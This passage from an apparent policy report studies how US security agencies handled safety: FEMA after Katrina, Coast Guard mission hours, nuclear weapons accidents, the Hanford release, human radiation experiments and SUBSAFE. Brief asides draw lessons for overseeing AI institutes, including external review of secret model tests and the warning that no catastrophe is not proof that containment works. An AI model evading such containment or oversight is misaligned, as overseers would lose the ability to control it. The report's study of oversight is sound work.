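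The department's grants to local emergency services support that view. GAO calculated that almost three of every four dollars in 2005 went to three programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism. Those programmes received about $2.4 billion, while programmes covering all hazards received about $960 million. All-hazards funding had also grown since 2001, but more slowly, and the administration proposed cutting it to about $720 million for 2006. Twelve of the 15 emergencies that the White House had chosen for planning were terrorist attacks.

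The people receiving the money often disagreed with these priorities. Of 39 emergency departments that answered GAO's question about the government's training, exercises and grants, 31 said these did not cover all hazards. Officials in ten departments pointed out that they were much more likely to face a hurricane, flood or wildfire than a terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction. GAO's sample wasn't representative, but the complaint was reasonable. Many departments responded by buying equipment they could use for both terrorism and natural disasters, partly so that it wouldn't end up "rotting on the shelf", as one official put it.

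GAO released its findings on 11 August 2005. Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana 18 days later, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Federal help was slow, and thousands of people went days without enough food or water. Congress concluded that FEMA had weakened inside a department whose leaders concentrated on terrorism, according to The Invading Sea, a Florida environmental news site. State emergency managers told Congress that FEMA had become "emaciated and anemic".

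The security mission doesn't explain all of the failure. Engineers had designed some of New Orleans's flood walls badly, long before 2001. Local officials ordered an evacuation too late, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little disaster experience before he joined the agency. FEMA had paid for an exercise in 2004 that simulated a major hurricane hitting the city, but it postponed a follow-up workshop for lack of travel money.

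The Coast Guard, which was in the same department, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in the city. It already had boats, helicopters and crews that went out on rescues every week. Being in a security department probably mattered less than whether an agency still had its own staff and equipment for the job.

### New duties without new money

The Department of Homeland Security absorbed 22 agencies and almost a quarter of a million staff. President Bush had opposed creating such a department, but then proposed a larger one than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that he didn't want to lose a major political fight and also saw a chance to weaken domestic regulation.

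He could do this without repealing any laws. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors checking ships for oil leaks, and its new department tells it to guard ports as well. If it gets no more staff and moves 40 inspectors to the ports, its environmental work falls by 40%, even though Congress hasn't changed the environmental law. Cohen and colleagues call the older duties "legacy mandates" and contend that giving agencies new responsibilities without promising bigger budgets all but forced them to neglect these mandates.

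Cohen and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence about motive. The White House promised that the merger would cost nothing extra and considered adding the agencies that regulate nuclear power and aviation. It pressed for the largest possible department although some of its own aides warned of risks to security. Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say how far Bush and his advisers consciously meant to weaken the older duties. An ambitious president who underestimated the cost of a merger might have done much the same. They also conclude that homeland security itself suffered, so it did not get the full benefit of what the other missions lost.

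Their strongest example is the Coast Guard, which polices fishing, inspects ships and deals with oil spills as well as guarding ports. Cuéllar reports in *Running Aground* (2007) that after the 2001 attacks, the hours Coast Guard boats and aircraft spent protecting fish stocks and other marine life fell by a third, those on marine safety by 43%, and those on environmental protection by 64%. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2003) reports that even hunting drug smugglers, which the government later counted as a security mission, fell well below earlier levels.

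Most of these falls came before the Coast Guard joined the new department, so the sudden demand for port patrols caused them, and the merger can at most have prolonged them. Cuéllar's count of new safety and environmental rules suggests another cause, the Bush administration's dislike of regulation, which would have led it to issue fewer rules anyway. The yearly average had already dropped from about 3.8 under President Clinton to 2.6 in Bush's first two years, and was about two after the merger.

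Weak measurement also made the neglect harder to see, as the economists' multitask model would predict. The Coast Guard judged its protection of fish stocks by the share of fishermen who were obeying the rules when it boarded their boats. If it boarded fewer boats, that share could stay high while more fishermen broke the law.

But the hours later recovered. The table's figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012), and the earlier hours were calculated from the percentages in that review.

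| Coast Guard missions | Hours a year before September 2001 | Hours in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | About 186,000 | 355,586 |
| Everything else | About 298,000 | 328,008 |
| Share spent on everything else | 62% | 48% |

By 2011 security had grown to more than half of the Coast Guard's work, but its other missions were still getting about 10% more hours than before the 2001 attacks. The total time spent on other work hadn't permanently fallen because boats and aircraft were in use for about 40% more hours. The auditors didn't verify the Coast Guard's figures. The totals also don't show how little time some small missions got. Environmental protection took only 4,682 hours in 2011, down from a peak of 29,039 the year before, when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig spilled millions of barrels into the Gulf of Mexico.

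### What the security money paid for

Public health departments lost staff to the smallpox campaign, but they also gained funding after the 2001 attacks. Federal preparedness grants to states and cities jumped to more than $900 million in 2002, and many departments used them to hire epidemiologists and improve laboratories. The grants then shrank to about $675 million by 2020 as memories of 2001 faded. The 2008 recession hurt health departments more than counter-terrorism did, since local departments lost about a sixth of their staff over the following decade.

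Influenza preparedness received dedicated funding after bird flu spread in Asia. Bush asked for $7.1 billion in November 2005, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two instalments. Part of it paid for the masks that officials handed out in 2009. The request came two months after Hurricane Katrina embarrassed the administration. It shows that officials preoccupied with terrorists could still respond to a natural threat once it looked frightening enough.

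Biodefence also paid for things that proved useful in natural outbreaks. After 2001 the government funded two national and 13 regional high-containment laboratories, and *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* notes that they were also meant to help in outbreaks of any origin. The government also spent heavily to develop a smallpox vaccine that became the main vaccine against mpox in 2022, although most of the earlier American supply had expired by then.

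The best example is the Covid-19 vaccines. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines from messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a protein. The military wanted a quick way to protect troops against an unfamiliar germ. In 2020 Moderna used messenger RNA in one of the first Covid vaccines, and the federal biodefence agency BARDA put almost $1 billion into its development.

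Security money deserves only part of the credit for the mRNA Covid vaccines. University scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades, and researchers studying HIV and the MERS coronavirus also made essential discoveries. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* lists 46 grants for RNA technology, worth about $512 million, and one $56 million grant for the family of viruses that includes the Covid virus. It sorts the grants by disease or technology, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from biodefence.

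On balance, the emphasis on terrorism improved laboratory preparation for pandemics in the United States but left some public services less prepared. Biodefence brought new money to research, and little of it was taken from work on other diseases. Crowding out was most serious where officials added duties without adding staff, as in local health departments in 2003 and the Coast Guard after the 2001 attacks. The emphasis on terrorism also weakened FEMA, though poor leadership and older mistakes contributed to its failure in New Orleans.

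### Which safeguards worked

Congress tried several remedies, including letting local services buy equipment for more than one purpose. DHS said its grant rules had always allowed this, but after complaints it promoted the flexibility more actively in 2005. This cost almost nothing and worked best for equipment such as radios and protective suits. The grants still couldn't pay for something that only a flood or pandemic would require.

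In December 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which made one senior health official responsible for medical emergencies of every kind and created BARDA to fund vaccines and drugs against both natural and deliberate threats. BARDA's role in 2020 was a success for the all-hazards approach. But while the law was in force, officials spent nearly half of the stockpile's budget on anthrax vaccine and did not replace the masks, so the all-hazards mission did not determine how they divided the money.

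The Coast Guard had a more specific protection. Section 888 of the law that created DHS forbids the secretary to substantially reduce any of the Coast Guard's missions, and orders the inspector general to review its performance every year, with particular attention to the non-security missions. Hours on those missions recovered while this rule was in force. The rule's effect is uncertain, because bigger budgets must have helped and the Deepwater Horizon spill would have required a large response anyway. But the annual reviews did let outsiders see whether the older work was disappearing. An AI institute could similarly publish its staff hours on hacking, biological misuse and the models' own behavior without revealing what its tests had found.

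FEMA received similar protection after Katrina. A 2006 law required its leaders to have experience in emergency management and let the agency report directly to the president during disasters. Federal law also forbids the homeland security secretary from substantially cutting FEMA's functions, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Proposed Changes to FEMA and the Future of Federal Disaster Response* points out.

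The legal protection has been weaker in practice. In 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, left FEMA's formal responsibilities in place but began to require her personal approval for spending above $100,000, including FEMA's. Officials told reporters that this slowed help after deadly floods in Texas that July. Markwayne Mullin replaced her in March 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment found that his clearest break with her policies was in how the department oversees FEMA.

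## How did the nuclear weapons establishment treat accidents and harm to its own citizens?

The American nuclear weapons programme created many of its own dangers, whereas hurricanes and influenza come from outside government. Its bombs might explode by accident, and its tests and factories spread radioactive material over American towns and farms. A security agency that uses AI could face a similar conflict, because it would rely on the same technology that might go wrong.

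### Two bombs over North Carolina

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. The plane was on airborne alert, in which nuclear weapons were kept in the air so that a surprise Soviet attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

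To drop a Mark 39 on purpose, the crew pulled out its safety pins with a cord and sent a 28-volt signal that moved a switch from "safe" to "armed". Once the bomb left the plane, a generator supplied power, pressure switches checked the height, a parachute opened, a timer started the batteries, and another switch sent the firing signal on impact.

At Goldsboro, the break-up of the plane did much of this without any action by the crew. Engineers from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical and safety systems, examined both weapons. The table follows their findings as reported in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) by the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents.

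| Part | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins | Came out as the plane broke up | Accounts differ |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer and high-voltage battery | Worked | Timer did not start the battery |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | Impact turned it to "armed" but damaged its contacts |

The first bomb landed almost intact, and its impact switch sent the firing signal. Only the arm/safe switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

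Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memorandum that became public in 2013. According to Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, Jones counted four safety mechanisms. Two didn't work in the air and a third failed during the fall, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He concluded that the bomb wasn't safe enough for airborne alert.

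The switch had a poor record. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes an internal Sandia film in which engineers mention more than 30 incidents where it had been operated by accident. The film also gives a more comforting interpretation, that the bomb worked as designed, since nobody had armed it and it didn't explode.

The Goldsboro accident shows how counting safety devices can mislead. If four devices each fail in one crash out of 100, and fail independently, all four will fail together once in 100 million crashes. But at Goldsboro the failures were not independent, because the break-up of the plane set off most of the arming sequence. Two years earlier, a Sandia study had estimated the risk of a spontaneous nuclear explosion, leaving aside human error, at one in 100 million.

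Airborne alert continued for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland. The US Navy needed almost three months to recover another from the sea. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and the explosives in its four bombs scattered plutonium there too. The Pentagon then stopped the flights, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) recounts.

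### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always explodes when they order it to and never explodes otherwise. These aims conflict because each lock added to prevent accidents might fail to open in war. If a bomb works 95% of the time, adding three locks that each open correctly 99% of the time lowers that to about 92%. A commander would lose roughly three working bombs in every 100 to protect against an accident that may never happen.

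The conflict became sharper in the late 1950s. Older bombs had a removable nuclear core, which crews kept apart from the explosives until they needed it. New "sealed-pit" weapons had the core built in, so they were always ready. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion from these weapons negligible, and a briefer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, the civilian chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons, pointed out that a crash could still scatter plutonium, as one later did at Palomares, and force people to leave their homes.

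Neither side was careless about safety. The 1959 Sandia study accepted that readiness made absolute safety impossible and described the job as "playing percentages". It also argued that preventing accidents served military interests, because an accidental explosion might lead politicians to restrict nuclear weapons or might look like the start of a war. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wanted to balance safety with quick reaction. For operational reasons, he proposed scrapping the cords that pulled out the safety pins in favor of other arrangements. Those cords pulled the pins out at Goldsboro when the plane broke up, so his change would probably have made the bomb safer.

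Pride also got in the way of safety. Sandia's engineers designed sensors to keep a weapon from arming until it was in flight, and called them "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this story from a history by William Stevens, who spent about 30 years on weapons safety at Sandia. It also describes an accident in South Dakota in December 1964, when a fault during maintenance knocked a warhead off its missile and it fell 75 feet to the silo floor. The Air Force was ready to move the warhead without outside advice. Laboratory staff warned that static electricity might set something off, and recommended afterwards that they respond to any such accident "whether requested or not".

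### Sixteen years from warning to ban

By the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers were especially worried about fire. A burning plane could melt a bomb's insulation and char its circuit boards, which could then conduct electricity along unplanned paths. To address this, the engineers combined a "strong link", a switch that would close only for one complicated signal, with a "weak link", a part that would fail early in a fire and disable the bomb.

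In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter warning that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed repair or retirement. Engineers took a board of burnt and crushed components to Washington to support the warning. According to the National Security Archive, some defence officials were angry because they saw it as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile, and both the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed acting.

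A formal review then found that nobody could calculate how unsafe some of the weapons were. Senior officials reasoned that they could order more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones, since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. Sandia named four weapon types that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types were still a concern seven years later.

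The dispute became public over another weapon, a short-range missile carried by B-52s. Officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, evaded questions about the missile's warhead until Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified and the Washington Post published the story. In 1990, 16 years after Fowler's letter, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. All the bombers came off alert in 1991, as the Cold War ended.

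This delay is good evidence that a security mission can lead officials to tolerate a danger their own experts have identified. But those experts also worked in the weapons programme. Sandia's safety engineers had technical knowledge, a budget and the job of preventing accidents, which made safety their critical task in Wilson's terms. AISI's alignment researchers are in a similar position inside a security institute. The Sandia engineers couldn't make commanders act, though, and for years few people outside the programme knew enough to help them.

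### Luck or good management?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, used the nuclear arsenal to test two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without error if leaders put safety first, provide backups and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are inevitable when a system is complicated and its parts affect one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Sagan expected the nuclear arsenal to support the first theory, because leaders had strong reasons to prevent a disaster and plenty of money to spend on safety.

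Sagan found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, officers in California launched a test missile on schedule, although crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack. Backup systems also created danger. The B-52 that crashed in Greenland was there to confirm, if communications failed, that an early-warning radar at Thule hadn't been destroyed. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the plane at once. He also argued that military organisations learned too little from near misses because reporting them honestly made someone look bad.

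The journalist Eric Schlosser reached a similar conclusion in *Command and Control* (2013). In September 1980, a worker at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a metal socket, which pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later, killing an airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead was closely related to one of the four weapons that Sandia considered urgent.

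The opposing view is that the safeguards worked. The United States built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and moved them around the world for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. The last switch prevented one at Goldsboro, and the warhead at Damascus didn't explode either. On this view, near misses show the value of several layers of protection, and Sagan counted the system's successes as failures. Wellerstein, though alarmed by Goldsboro, agrees that current weapons are much safer.

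But the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weak evidence that the weapons were safe. The Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one-in-20 chance that none of them caused one (0.91³² ≈ 0.05). The real risk was probably far lower, since many of the bombs had no core installed. The record rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with both a risk of one in 100 and a risk of one in a million. The officials who cited it in the 1970s to justify waiting were therefore relying on evidence that couldn't show how large the risk was. An AI agency might make the same mistake if it took the absence of a catastrophe as proof that its containment worked.

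### Fallout in the milk

Nuclear tests certainly harmed people, as accidents might have done. Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded nearly 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. The explosions released iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that drifted across the country and settled on grass. Cows and goats ate the grass, and children drank their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, absorbs iodine, so it received most of the radiation.

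In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that this fallout would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer, with a central estimate of 49,000, or about three cases for every 10,000 Americans alive during the tests. *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 1999) concluded that the true number was probably in the lower part of the range, because cancer records showed little sign of a widespread increase. It added that this kind of thyroid cancer rarely kills. Children who regularly drank milk from a family cow or, especially, a family goat were at greatest risk.

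Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about 3% is left after 40 days. Families near the test site could have avoided most of the danger by using powdered or stored milk for a few weeks after each test. But scientists only gradually understood that milk was important, and national milk monitoring began in the late 1950s, after most of the tests. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, and the Army measured the fallout around the site for the first three years, until the Public Health Service, a civilian agency, took over in 1954.

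Civilian health officials were slow too. Congress ordered the thyroid study in 1983, and the National Cancer Institute finished most of it about six years before publishing it. The institute had no weapons program to protect, so a security mission can't explain that delay.

### The release at Hanford

In December 1949 officials deliberately released radioactive gas from Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Hanford's normal emissions had become too clean for a good test.

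The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994, described the test in its 1995 report. It drew on a declassified account that a Hanford radiation-safety specialist co-wrote in 1950. Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that the iodine-131 could decay. For this test, workers waited only 16 days and didn't run the scrubbers that usually removed about 90% of the iodine. Because iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, fuel cooled for 16 days contains about 600 times as much of it as fuel cooled for 90 days (2^(74/8) ≈ 609). Roughly 8,000 curies of iodine went up the chimney. GAO puts the total release of radioactive material at almost 28,000 curies.

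The weather was unsuitable for the test, and the gas hung over the area for several days. Some vegetation contained up to 400 times the concentration that officials then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Nobody told nearby residents, and the release did not become public until 1986, after activists had asked the Energy Department for documents.

ACHRE judged that the December test had quite a limited effect on public health. It released about 1% as much iodine as Hanford had given off during its worst years, 1945 to 1947. After the AEC took charge, its advisers decided that wartime risks were no longer justified, and by 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. Hanford's manager thought the test had come close enough to dangerous levels that his health staff would resist repeating it. So the AEC cut pollution sharply in its routine work, then set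 those precautions aside when intelligence officials wanted an experiment.

Hanford's safety work sometimes relied on deception. In 1946, while the Army ran Hanford, a biologist visited farms with two security agents to measure iodine in the animals' thyroids. The agents introduced him as an Agriculture Department expert testing a device for judging the animals' health. The farmers cooperated fully and learned nothing about the contamination.

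Some of this secrecy had a sound reason. The Soviet Union might have hidden its factories better if it had known how the Air Force planned to find them, and emissions data could have helped it estimate American plutonium production. But officials could have warned families about the danger of the gas without revealing the purpose of the test, although a warning would have prompted questions.

### The memorandum of 1947

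Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of it so that they could set safety limits for workers. The results became the basis of widely used safety procedures, but the main report was not available to the public until 1971.

In a memorandum of 17 April 1947 called "Medical Experiments on Humans", Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked that the agency release no document on such experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found other decisions to keep information secret in which officials cited embarrassment or lawsuits and didn't mention national security. The AEC said publicly that it kept secrets only for security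 reasons.

The AEC also had a consent rule, set by its general manager in 1947, which required that patients be informed and that the research have some prospect of helping them. The Spokesman-Review's *Records Show Aec Hid Human Testing* reports that officials went on to ignore it. ACHRE found that the AEC's medical advisers made consent a condition for declassifying older experiments, so an experiment could stay secret because its subject hadn't consented.

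Many of the experiments used only tiny amounts of radioactive material, and after about 1950 officials rarely classified the existence of a study on people. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee concluded that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. Families near Hanford no longer trusted official reassurances, even those that may have been correct.

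### Civilians with a weapons mission

Civilian control didn't prevent neglect. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take control of atomic energy away from the Army. Its five commissioners were civilians, and the agency also promoted nuclear power and medical research. But it took part in the Hanford release, withheld information about experiments to avoid lawsuits and delayed action on unsafe bombs.

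The case of the uranium miners makes it easier to tell the possible causes apart. From 1948 the AEC bought all the uranium that American mines could produce, and thousands of men, many of them Navajo, went to work underground. The mines contained radon, a radioactive gas, and ventilation would have removed most of it. European doctors had known since the 19th century that uranium miners often died of lung cancer, and early measurements showed more radon in American mines than in European ones.

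Merril Eisenbud, a safety specialist in the AEC's New York office, recommended putting health rules into the contracts with mine owners. The office was already enforcing limits for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs. AEC headquarters replied that it had no legal authority over the mines and moved uranium buying to a new section in Washington. ACHRE compares the two hazards:

| | Beryllium | Uranium mining |
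|---|---|---|
| Main buyer | AEC | AEC |
| AEC's legal authority over private firms | Disputed | Disputed |
| When people fell ill | Soon after exposure | After ten years or more |
| Newspaper coverage in the late 1940s | Considerable | Little |
| AEC's response | Enforced limits | Left it to the states |

The AEC and its weapons mission were the same for beryllium and uranium mining, so neither can explain why the agency handled the two differently. Beryllium killed people quickly enough for newspapers to notice, which fits the economists' model in which an agency puts effort into results that others can see. The mission still mattered because it made the AEC keen to get cheap uranium quickly, and hundreds of miners died early.

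The Public Health Service measured the radon in the uranium mines and understood the danger by 1951. It had no weapons mission, but it couldn't enter private mines without the owners' permission. To get in, its researchers agreed not to warn the miners. They then examined the men for years to see who would develop cancer. Duncan Holaday, who ran the study, later testified that the researchers "knew perfectly well" that this was wrong. AISI and CAISI also depend on companies' consent for access, though nothing suggests they have accepted such a condition.

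The weapons mission and secrecy therefore explain more of the harm than whether officials were military or civilian, but not all of it. Military officers asked for the Hanford test and played down the risk of accidents, while civilians approved or tolerated much of what followed. The mission gave officials a reason to accept harm to other people, and secrecy made it unlikely that anyone would hold them responsible. However, doctors who had no weapons mission and didn't work in secret also mistreated people. From 1932 to 1972 the Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and published papers about them. Low standards of consent and contempt for poor people would have caused some of the same abuses even without a weapons programme.

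### Checks from outside

Most of these problems came to light when someone outside the agencies obtained documents or when an insider talked.

| Danger or harm | Insiders knew | Outsiders could act | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons at risk in a fire | 1974 | 1990 | Congressional interest and a leak |
| Hanford release | 1949 | 1986 | Requests for documents |
| Plutonium injections | 1945–47 | 1993 | A newspaper named the patients |
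| Radon in mines | 1951 | 1967 | Miners' deaths and press reports |

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the same body both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the bomb factories mostly continued to oversee themselves. After serious safety problems at several of them, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board has five civilian members who can see classified information. It can't fine anyone, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. It has no authority over the Navy's reactors, which have their own safety system.

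The courts did little for people who were already ill. In 1984 a federal judge called the miners' case a "tragedy of the nuclear age" but ruled against them because the law protects many government policy decisions from lawsuits. Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which offered $100,000 to uranium miners and $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and developed certain cancers. A law passed in 2000 covered workers in the weapons factories. The 1990 scheme lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it a year later with larger payments for people downwind of the tests, but it has never covered people who lived near Hanford.

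The safety board is the more useful model for AI, because its staff can look for problems before anyone gets hurt. Under the June 2026 order on frontier models, no outside body has a comparable right to examine the NSA's secret tests. Such a right can be hard to keep. In 2018 the Energy Department tried to restrict the board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to pass a law strengthening that access the following year.

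## Why did the US Navy's reactor and submarine programmes become safe?

The US Navy writes and enforces the safety rules for its own reactors, and no outside regulator licenses them. The nuclear weapons factories worked in much the same way until 1988, with bad results. But according to the official record, no American naval reactor has had an accident, and no submarine has sunk after passing SUBSAFE, the Navy's certification programme against flooding. These two programmes are the best evidence that a security body can take accidents seriously even when no enemy causes them.

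### Rickover's reactors

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few colleagues to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors work. Two years later the Navy put him in charge of a small nuclear power branch. He then agreed with the Atomic Energy Commission to run its naval reactor work as well, so he had authority in both organisations. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in 1955, according to the official history by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). Rickover ran the programme, usually called Naval Reactors, for more than 33 years.

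Rickover was forced to retire in 1982, at 82. President Reagan wanted to keep the arrangement, so he issued Executive Order 12344 as Rickover left. The order's text, from the Reagan Library (1982), puts one person in charge of naval reactor work in both the Navy and the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's part of that work. The director serves for eight years, and the two departments' secretaries can end the term early only if they both agree. The director controls design, construction, inspection, training and repair, and sets the radiation rules that protect workers and the public. A December 2025 law keeps the order in force until Congress changes it, according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

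The director's eight-year term isn't guaranteed, since one recent director left after about three years to run the whole Navy. But it gives safety staff far more stability than CAISI had in 2026, when a director lasted about three months. A future president could also revoke the June 2026 order on frontier models without asking Congress.

Headquarters engineers make the major technical decisions, and the programme posts its own representatives at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. Recruits spend 24 weeks in a classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor, then must qualify again on their first ship. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself. He shortened the front legs of the candidates' chair to see how they coped with sliding forward, according to *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026). The current director still interviews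 hundreds of candidates, as he told senators in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026).

### How good is the record?

By December 2024 the Navy had run reactors for more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year). A later programme summary, printed in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, gives more than 7,700. In July 2026 Williams, who heads the nuclear security agency that houses the programme, said the Navy's nuclear-powered ships had travelled over 179 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

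The Navy's 7,700 reactor-years without a reactor accident are a good record, but such accidents are rare everywhere, so the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true risk were one accident in every 2,500 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 5% chance of having none (e^(−7,700/2,500) ≈ 0.05). With 97 reactors running, that risk would mean an accident about every 26 years. Commercial power stations around the world have melted at least five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one-in-seven chance of melting none.

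Radiation doses are better evidence, because the programme measures them every year. Nobody in it has received more than 5 rem in a year since 1968, though this became the federal limit only in 1994. Operators now receive less than a tenth of the dose an average American gets from natural sources and medical scans. Large studies by Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins found no cancer risk linked to radiation among submariners or shipyard workers.

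Most of the other figures come from the programme itself. In September 2003 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the civilian board that oversees the weapons factories, praised Naval Reactors' commitment to protecting the public, but it was responding to reports that Naval Reactors had sent it. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments take their own samples near ships and bases, and have found no discernible effect on the environment. But Houston told senators that the programme has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it in disused buildings.

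### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy's best explanation, given to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan 2003), is that a pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. On this account, spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

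The shipyard had received a warning about Thresher's silver-brazed joints, about 3,000 of which were exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During the last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of these with ultrasound, a new technique, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were, but the ship sailed anyway.

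The reactor's part in the accident is awkward for Naval Reactors. Even in this programme, shutting down a reactor to protect it could endanger the submarine, which needs power to climb from great depth. Rickover's engineers later shortened the restart procedure.

### SUBSAFE step by step

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, analyses its methods in *Engineering a Safer World*. They work roughly like this:

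1. Engineers draw a boundary around the parts that keep water out or help the crew recover from flooding. Fire, weapons, reactor safety and the success of the mission all fall outside it, so that the strictest rules apply to a manageable number of things.
2. For each part inside the boundary, workers produce "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that somebody else can check, such as signed weld records and test results. The evidence covers design, material, fabrication and testing. If it is missing, the Navy won't certify the part, however good the work was. Estimates of the probability of failure don't count, because inspectors usually can't verify them.
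3. When the submarine is complete, its programme manager presents the evidence to a senior officer, with the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Any of them can stop the process until somebody resolves a problem. A second review follows the sea trials.
4. Whenever anyone later opens up a certified part, the people who authorise, do and test the work sign for it. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical equipment at fixed intervals.
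5. Teams of 20 to 30 people audit the ships and the organisations that work on them. About 80% of each team comes from other SUBSAFE sites and the rest from headquarters.

Safety staff get their real power before certification, because programme managers, who answer for cost and schedule, may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has already approved. A separate safety office checks both the managers and the authority. Leveson reports that SUBSAFE requirements take priority when managers complain that they will cause delays, but adds that this depends on support from the top.

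The Navy also appeals to people's emotions. Everyone involved takes yearly training that includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### Before and after

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Leveson's chart lists 15. Since 1963 the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

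Scorpion wasn't SUBSAFE certified, so the Navy can say that it has never lost a certified submarine. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme wouldn't have prevented, though experts still disagree about what sank Scorpion. But its lack of certification also shows that five years after Thresher sank, the Navy was still sending submarines to sea without completing the safety work, because it wanted them back in service quickly.

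The comparison with 1915 also overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since early submarines were primitive. Only three of the earlier losses came after the Second World War, and one of those followed a collision and another a battery fire. But even at the postwar rate of three losses in 18 years, the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by 2026. Better designs must explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

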